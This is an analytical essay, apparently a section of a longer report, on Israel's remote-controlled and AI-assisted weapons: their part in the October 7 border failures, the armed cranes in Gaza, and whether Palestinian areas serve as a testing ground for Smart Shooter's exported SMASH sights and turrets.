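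The Jaguars' role is harder to establish. The Jerusalem Post had linked the vehicle to a project on the northern part of the Gaza border, where Netiv HaAsara lies. Ynet's long account of the battle there mentions tanks, mortars, a drone and the remote guns, but not a Jaguar. Perhaps none was present, or none played a notable part.

### Did the remote weapons leave too few soldiers?

Many critics blame the October 7 disaster on trust in technology. Bob's *What will IDF's October 7 probes discover about Israel's Gaza defense policies?* predicted that inquiries would find the army had relied too heavily on its multi-billion-dollar fence. New Lines Magazine's *How Changes in the Israeli Military Led to the Failure* makes a similar case, though it also blames incompetence and the dehumanisation of Palestinians. According to this argument, the army posted fewer soldiers because it believed cameras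 and guns could hold the border, and had too few when the equipment failed.

The army has changed how it talks about replacing soldiers with machines. When it introduced Roeh-Yoreh in 2008, an official told Greenberg that the system was "not supposed to replace soldiers on the ground". In 2021, the army was promoting the Jaguar as a robot that could replace them.

The Netiv HaAsara inquiry criticised "overreliance on barriers and technology", and the garrison there had shrunk from about 40 soldiers to a small squad after a round of fighting in 2021. But the inquiry attributed the cut to overconfidence after that fighting, and Ynet does not report that commanders withdrew the soldiers because they had remote guns.

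By 6:55 that morning, 37 soldiers faced three attackers, so a shortage of soldiers doesn't explain what happened next, either. The remote gun performed better than most of the village's defenders. Four soldiers assigned to the village had gone to nearby greenhouses with dead radio batteries. The village's security coordinator had told 25 armed volunteers to stay at home, and the brigade had ordered two tanks not to take up their usual positions.

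The strongest rival explanation is that the army misjudged Hamas. The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, concluded that junior analysts and border observers had correctly warned of a large attack and that their superiors ignored them. One officer, a former observer, told Rotlevy and colleagues that she could report and advise but not make the decision. According to DW, the army's own inquiry found that nobody had challenged its view of Hamas for years or discussed what would happen if that view was wrong.

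That misjudgement explains the failure better than the technology does. An army that expected a mass assault would be unlikely to have left four guns with one working control station, or the Nahal Oz base with the "lone guard" of Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*. It would probably have protected the guns against drones too. The remote weapons may have made complacency easier, because a quiet screen can make a border seem secure, but the main error was believing that a thin defence of any kind would be enough.

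The Federal's *How did Israel’s intelligence network fail?* reports that violence in the West Bank had also drawn some military resources there, and that a political fight over the courts had strained the army's cohesion. Determining how much each cause mattered would require the army's staffing decisions for the border and the reasons given at the time. In November 2025 the army's chief of staff declared its internal investigations finished and called for a wider one, while the government delayed setting up a state commission, according to AFP's *Israel army chief urges 'systemic' probe into Oct 7 attack* (2025).

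### More remote weapons after the attack

Israel continued to use remote weapons after the failure. Ynet's *IDF introduces array of unmanned weapons in Gaza war* reported that the army brought thousands of remotely activated systems into the war. One was the Panda, an Israel Aerospace Industries excavator. Engineers drive it remotely to look for tunnels, a task that would make the driver of an ordinary excavator an easy target. After ten and a half months of fighting, CTech's *Robots of war* called Gaza the densest area in the world for robots and remotely operated tools of war.

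Israel Aerospace Industries has also offered a new border defense system, described in CTech's *Arrow developer IAI unveils new autonomous border defense system*. A small team in a control room runs its sensors, armed drones and autonomous ground vehicles. The company's chief executive, Boaz Levy, said the system draws on lessons from the failures of 7 October and is "highly survivable". Mobile drones should be harder to destroy than a gun fixed to a roof. The small team is more worrying, because at Netiv HaAsara there were more guns than people able to fire them. The company says the system passed tests that simulated complex attacks, but CTech does not report the results.

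In December 2024 Israeli Army Radio reported that the army would bring Roeh-Yoreh to the West Bank, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*. To stop armed attacks and infiltrations, the army planned to put dozens of towers at settlement entrances and important control points, starting with the places it considered most dangerous. Reconnaissance Unit 636 would operate them. Production had begun, but that does not show that any tower went into service.

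WAFA, the official Palestinian news agency, reports in *Israel plans to deploy automated weapon systems in the West Bank* (2024) that soldiers would control these towers from command centres. Middle East Eye's headline calls them "automated", but its article also describes a remotely controlled gun. The claim that the towers would fire "without human intervention" is therefore wrong. These guns are built to kill, however, so the plan was still a large step beyond the crowd-control turrets in Hebron and Al-Aroub.

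Ynet reports that the Israeli police also intend to buy three of the systems to deal with drone smuggling in border areas. Officials were considering an urgent plan to use the system against Palestinians who cross the separation fence near Jerusalem without permits. Many Palestinians cross to find work, so an operator there would have to tell a labourer from an attacker at a distance. Ynet expects the plan to raise legal questions.

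### Who fires the guns on the cranes?

By June 2026 the army had put machine guns on cranes inside Gaza. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights' *Ongoing Genocide in Gaza* (2026) counts them at 23 places in the east of the Strip, behind the yellow line, the edge of the zone that Israeli forces hold under the ceasefire. The cranes also carry cameras that let soldiers see over ruins and tents. Mohanna and Bigot (2026) report in *Automatic machineguns on cranes threaten death from above for Gazans* that people now avoid rooftops and open ground.

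"Automatic" in that headline may mean only that these are machine guns. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights, a Gaza group whose field researchers documented the cranes, says soldiers operate "some" of the armed towers and cranes remotely. It does not explain how the others work, though a soldier could be stationed beside the gun. Neither the centre nor The New Arab's *Civilians in Gaza reportedly under fire from 'killer cranes' deployed by Israel* (2026) reports that software chooses the targets. Neither identifies the maker of the guns or quotes an explanation from the army, so calling them Roeh-Yoreh guns on a new mount would be a guess.

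The clearest report of an injury comes from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency. In its *Geneva Palais Briefing* (2026), a spokesman said that a gun on a crane had shot a 12-year-old girl in the chest while she was in her tent. Tamer Nahed, a journalist in Gaza, wrote that the cranes fired "randomly and almost continuously" and had killed three people that week, including a five-year-old girl.

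Other deaths are harder to attribute. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights links the cranes to the shooting of two men in Gaza City in mid-June, one of them hit in the head as he sat with friends at a café. But it says the source of the bullet at the café is unidentified, and that the fire reportedly came from an area with both cranes and other army positions. Soldiers on the ground and drones were also firing at people in Gaza on the same days. Gaza's health authorities had counted more than 1,000 deaths since the ceasefire began, but did not count those killed by the cranes separately.

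The guns can reach a large part of the population because the yellow line has moved. Israel held about half of Gaza when the ceasefire began and nearly 70% by July 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Strip is about 9 kilometres wide on average, so the remaining 30% would be less than 3 kilometres wide if it ran along the whole coast. A 12.7 mm gun at the line would cover most of that width, based on the 2,000-metre range that StrategyPage gives. Its bullets stay dangerous well beyond the distance at which anyone can aim them. The calibre of the crane guns is unknown, but the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights says they can fire across areas reaching to the coast.

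How much a human operator protects civilians also depends on her orders. In July 2026 the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) demanded that the army cancel a policy of firing on civilians because they are near the yellow line or have crossed it. According to ACRI's *Civilians Near or Crossing Gaza's Yellow Line Face Death* (2026), the line shifts and has no clear, continuous markings. A civilian may therefore cross it without knowing. If the crane operators follow such a policy, they still choose each target, but they are applying a rule that a machine could apply just as well.

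## Is Israel using Palestinian areas as a testing ground for weapons it exports?

Many critics of the Hebron gun believe that Israel tries weapons out on Palestinians and then sells them abroad. That belief combines three claims: the army tests weapons on Palestinians, this use improves the weapons, and it helps to sell them. The army has acknowledged the testing, at least for the turrets. There is little evidence on whether the testing improves the weapons. Combat use probably helps Smart Shooter's sales, but the Hebron turret seems to have contributed little or nothing to them.

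### The critics' case and Israel's reply

In an interview published by ZNetwork, Hebron activist Issa Amro said that the army tests its latest equipment on Palestinians, and "then they sell it to other countries". "We are not a training and simulation for Israeli companies," he said in the Los Angeles Times. Mona Shtaya of 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, has made the same complaint about tactics and software, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

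The Australian journalist Antony Loewenstein applied the argument to Israel's arms and surveillance industries in his book *The Palestine Laboratory: How Israel Exports the Technology of Occupation Around the World*. He published an excerpt, *The Palestine Laboratory and Gaza* (2023), two months into the Gaza war.

Francesca Albanese, the United Nations special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, is an independent expert who does not speak for the UN. In *From economy of occupation to economy of genocide* (2025), she writes that the occupation and repeated wars have provided "testing grounds for cutting-edge military capabilities", which sellers then market as "battle-proven". Her examples are air defence, drones, AI targeting tools and the American F-35 fighter, not checkpoint turrets. As evidence of this marketing, she cites a post by Israel's defence ministry and Loewenstein's book.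 In a second report that October, she called testing on Palestinians a "unique selling point" of Israeli military technology. Declassified Australia reproduces the passage in *Australia trials Israeli weapon system 'battle tested' in Gaza* (2025).

Israel's mission in Geneva called the first report "legally groundless, defamatory and a flagrant abuse of office", according to Al-Monitor's *UN expert says firms 'profiting' from 'genocide' of Palestinians* (2025). The article quotes no Israeli response specifically on weapons testing. Albanese said that 18 of the 48 companies she named had replied, most of them to deny wrongdoing.

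Some scholars who oppose the occupation also object to the laboratory argument. In *Reconsidering the laboratory thesis*, Machold (2018) grants that the argument has produced "powerful insights" but argues that it reinforces "misleading ideological tropes". For example, critics who say that Israel has perfected its weapons on Palestinians are also telling arms buyers that the weapons work, which may not be true.

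### Did the army test the turrets on Palestinians?

Yes, Israel is using Palestinian areas as a testing ground in the ordinary sense of the term. The army called the Hebron installation a pilot and told the Associated Press that the system was "being tested at this stage". Palestinians walked beneath the gun in Hebron, and witnesses in Al-Aroub said the turrets there fired at people. None of this shows that the army ran the pilot to help a company find customers.

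The army justified the turrets on security grounds, saying they would protect soldiers and make inaccurate fire less likely. Amro replied that the Hebron checkpoint already had plenty of fences, doors and gates, and that there was "no violence" there. The second claim was overstated, since demonstrators and soldiers had often clashed at the checkpoint. But the turrets could serve a security purpose and still be a test, just as a drug trial can be meant to help patients and still require their consent.

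Armies normally test equipment before buying a lot of it. ASDNews' *SMARTSHOOTER Awarded a $13M US Army Contract for SMASH 2000L* (2025) reports that the US Army put SMASH sights into a formation meant for testing new technology. American special forces also evaluated the sights in Syria. The United States had already used remotely controlled guns in Iraq, and South Korea had used them on its northern border. The makers treat their own army's use of their products as a recommendation. Smart Shooter's chief executive, Michal Mor, said that repeat Israeli orders reflect "continued confidence in their operational value", according to Defence Blog's *Israel buys more Smart Shooter’s AI-guided weapon station* (2026).

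That is a fair defence of trying weapons out, but it doesn't address Amro's complaint, which is about the people the weapons are pointed at. Police forces also try new equipment on the public without asking each person, but in a democracy the public can vote out the government responsible. Palestinians in the West Bank have no vote for the government that commands the soldiers at Checkpoint 56.

There is no report that the army asked residents of Hebron or Al-Aroub for consent, or told them what the pilot would measure. The army said it regulates the guns like any other weapon, according to *Israel deploys AI-powered robot guns that can track targets* (Min, 2022). That probably meant the army supervised its own trial, and it does not appear to have published any results. The peace group WILPF quoted Albanese's phrase for the occupation as a whole, "little oversight and zero accountability",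 which also fits what is publicly known about this pilot.

The trial may also have extended beyond the two known sites. Who Profits, a research group that tracks companies involved in the occupation, lists another Smart Shooter gun above the Aida refugee camp in Bethlehem, but gives no date for it.

The SMASH rifle sight has a longer and more troubling history than the turret. According to Who Profits, the army finished a pilot of the sight in 2018 and began issuing it to infantry brigades, which used it at the Gaza fence during that year's mass demonstrations. Who Profits does not link any deaths at the demonstrations to the sight, and the army had by then moved from the pilot to regular use. Still, soldiers were using a very new sight in front of crowds at a time when the army was firing live ammunition.

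### Has this use improved the weapons?

Mor suggested that operational use had helped improve the SMASH 3000 sight when she presented it in Brisbane in October 2022. She said the company had "incorporated all operational and technical insights from previous versions", making the sight more effective, smaller and lighter. The Hebron gun had been installed only a few weeks earlier, so it can hardly have contributed to those improvements.

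At least part of the change was ordinary engineering. Scott Thompson, who runs the company's American business, said the sight was about 40% lighter because of a lighter battery, smaller electronics cards and other advances (Wasserbly, 2022, *AUSA 2022*). Soldiers may have asked for a lighter sight, but that request would not have depended on whom they used it against.

Feedback from the Israeli army very likely shaped SMASH in a general way. Who Profits says that Israel's defence ministry directed and funded the system's development and ordered 2,250 sights in 2018. A small company working that closely with a customer will hear what soldiers like and what breaks. But there is no published example of a specific change that came from a lesson in Gaza or the West Bank.

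Developers could also use camera footage from Palestinian areas to improve tracking software like SMASH's, which benefits from training on more examples. A turret above a refugee camp could record people running, bunching together and disappearing behind smoke, all of which make tracking harder. Yonni Gedj of Israel Aerospace Industries described a similar use of data from his company's REX MKII, an armed robotic vehicle. "With every mission, the device collects more data which it then learns from," he said in Israel Hayom's *IAI unveils armed robot to patrol volatile borders*, without saying where those missions took place. Nobody has reported that Smart Shooter receives footage from Hebron or Al-Aroub, but the army could easily say whether it does.

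### Has it helped to sell them?

Smart Shooter was already advertising SMASH as "combat-proven" in May 2022, four months before the Hebron gun appeared. Defense Advancement's *SMART SHOOTER Presents SMASH Fire Control Systems at Marine Exhibition* (2022) says the proof came from "different ground forces worldwide", which could include American forces in Syria as well as Israeli forces.

The clearest case of Smart Shooter promoting a weapon through its use on Palestinian territory came after October 2023. On 22 November the company posted a photograph of Israeli special forces aiming rifles at a building in Gaza, with a caption about the SMASH 3000 "transforming Close Quarter Combat scenarios". Close-quarter combat means fighting people at short range, often inside buildings, so the post advertised the weapon for use against people rather than drones.

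The turret's advertising is vaguer. Smart Shooter offers the Hopper with "combat-proven deployment options", including a fixed mast, and recommends it for cities and borders, but does not mention Hebron. Defence Blog noted that even when the company announced new Israeli orders in 2026, it did not explain where or how the army had used the turret.

Smart Shooter and its critics agree that fighting has been good for its business. In December 2023 Mor told Ynet that rising orders had forced the plant to run around the clock, though some of that demand presumably came from the Israeli army. Relationships with foreign customers deepened after they saw how the equipment performed in battle, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli company Smart Shooter wins $1.1 million NATO counter-drone contract*. The company has an obvious commercial reason to say this, but it also knows its customers.

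National export figures are weaker evidence. Albanese wrote that the value of Israel's arms exports rose by 18% during the war and that the European Union took more than half of them in 2024. But according to a news report she cites, 2024 was the fourth record year in a row, so exports were growing before October 2023. European governments were also rearming after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and would have bought more weapons anyway, from Israel or elsewhere.

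### Who bought SMASH, and for what?

Nearly all of Smart Shooter's published foreign contracts are for rifle sights, which the buyers wanted to use against drones. The American approval of June 2020 came from the Pentagon office for countering small drones. Wasserbly describes it as a stamp of approval, not a contract. The British Army first announced 225 sights in 2023, and Fiorenza's *UK procures Smash C-UAS fire-control system* later put the order at 500.

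American orders then grew quickly, from "hundreds" of sights sold by October 2023 to thousands in use by September 2026. The four orders from early 2026 listed in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel's Smart Shooter wins $5.8 million contract with US Marine Corps* add up to $18.3 million before options. Globes' *Smart Shooter wins $150m US drone interception deal* (2026) reports that the September agreement sets terms for up to $150 million of orders over three years, but does not commit the Pentagon to buying that much.

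| Date | Buyer | What it approved or bought | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Pentagon counter-drone office | Approval of the SMASH system | No contract | Wasserbly |
| October 2022 | US Army | Rifle sights against drones | Not stated | Wasserbly |
| 2023, probably rising to 500 in 2024 | British Army | Rifle sights against drones | Not stated | Fiorenza |
| June 2025 | US Army | Rifle sights for a test formation | $13 million | ASDNews |
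| August 2025 | Australian Defence Force | Rifle sights and training, for a counter-drone trial | A$496,000 | Declassified Australia |
| March 2026 | US counter-drone task force | SMASH systems | $2.4 million | The Jerusalem Post |
| May 2026 | US Army | SMASH systems | $10.7 million | The Jerusalem Post |
| June 2026 | US Navy | SMASH systems | $1.8 million | The Jerusalem Post |
| June 2026 | US Marine Corps | Rifle sights | $3.4 million, or $5.8 million with options | The Jerusalem Post |
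| September 2026 | US counter-drone task force | Framework for rifle sights | Up to $150 million | Globes |
| November 2026 | A European NATO member | Rifle sights, with options that include the Hopper | $1.1 million | The Jerusalem Post |

The Hebron pilot cannot have helped SMASH win Pentagon approval, as one version of the critics' claim would require. The Pentagon approved SMASH more than two years before the pilot and a month before Smart Shooter launched the Hopper. Later buyers could have known about Hebron, but they were buying a different product for a different job. Using a turret to fire sponge-tipped bullets into a street gives an army almost no evidence about whether a soldier with a rifle can hit a drone.

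A broader version of the claim, that Israeli military use helps sell the weapon abroad, is still plausible. Israeli infantry had been using the sights since 2018, so the Pentagon was looking at a weapon already in service. That record may well have helped Smart Shooter get into foreign trials, though the tests that the British, the Dutch and the US Marines then ran probably mattered more. Globes reports that Israeli soldiers have used the sight against attack drones in the war that began in October 2023. That experience is much closer to what foreign buyers need than anything that happened in Hebron.

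If use in Hebron had helped sell weapons abroad, the turret is the product that foreign armies should have bought. The only buyer in the published turret contracts is Israel, which signed agreements worth up to about $5 million in May 2026 and $2.5 million in June. Smart Shooter has tried to sell the turret abroad. Shephard Media's *Smartshooter seeks US military interest in remote control fire control stations* describes a Hopper linked to a radar at a US Marine exhibition, where Thompson explained how it could track drones. The NATO member in the November contract can order Hoppers until the end of 2028. Neither case is a completed sale, and neither appears to involve crowd control. Companies need not announce every contract, however, so there may be sales that have not been made public.

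The evidence on robotic vehicles is similar. When Israel Aerospace Industries took the REX MKII to a London arms fair in September 2021, the Associated Press noted that the army was patrolling the Gaza border with a smaller but similar vehicle, the Jaguar. The news agency made that connection, not the company in its sales material. The company has since used the border more directly in its marketing. Its chief executive said that its newer border defence system draws on the lessons of 7 October, presenting the system as a way to prevent another such failure.

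### Have buyers or investors objected?

Because of Gaza, 61 British members of parliament signed a motion against a possible £2 billion army training contract for the UK subsidiary of Elbit, Israel's largest arms manufacturer (UK Parliament, *Armed Forces Training Contract and Elbit Systems*, 2025). Such motions do not bind the government.

Smart Shooter listed on the Tel Aviv stock exchange in March 2026. Its shares rose by almost 31% on the day after it announced the American framework, taking the company's value above 1 billion shekels. But it lost $4.9 million in the first half of the year on revenue of $16.3 million.

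Declassified Australia objected to the SMASH trial because of Gaza and tried to find out how Australia's defence department had chosen the sight. The contract was small, enough for at most 11 sights at the quoted price of A$42,000 each, but Smart Shooter's local director called it a "strategic breakthrough" that could lead to further purchases. The outlet asked for the purchase documents in September 2025. The department found 11 documents, consulted Smart Shooter and refused to release any of them. It said they contained parts of the company's commercial offer and that disclosure could harm the company's ability to compete. The documents might show whether Smart Shooter used its record in Gaza to win the trial, and how much that record mattered to the department.
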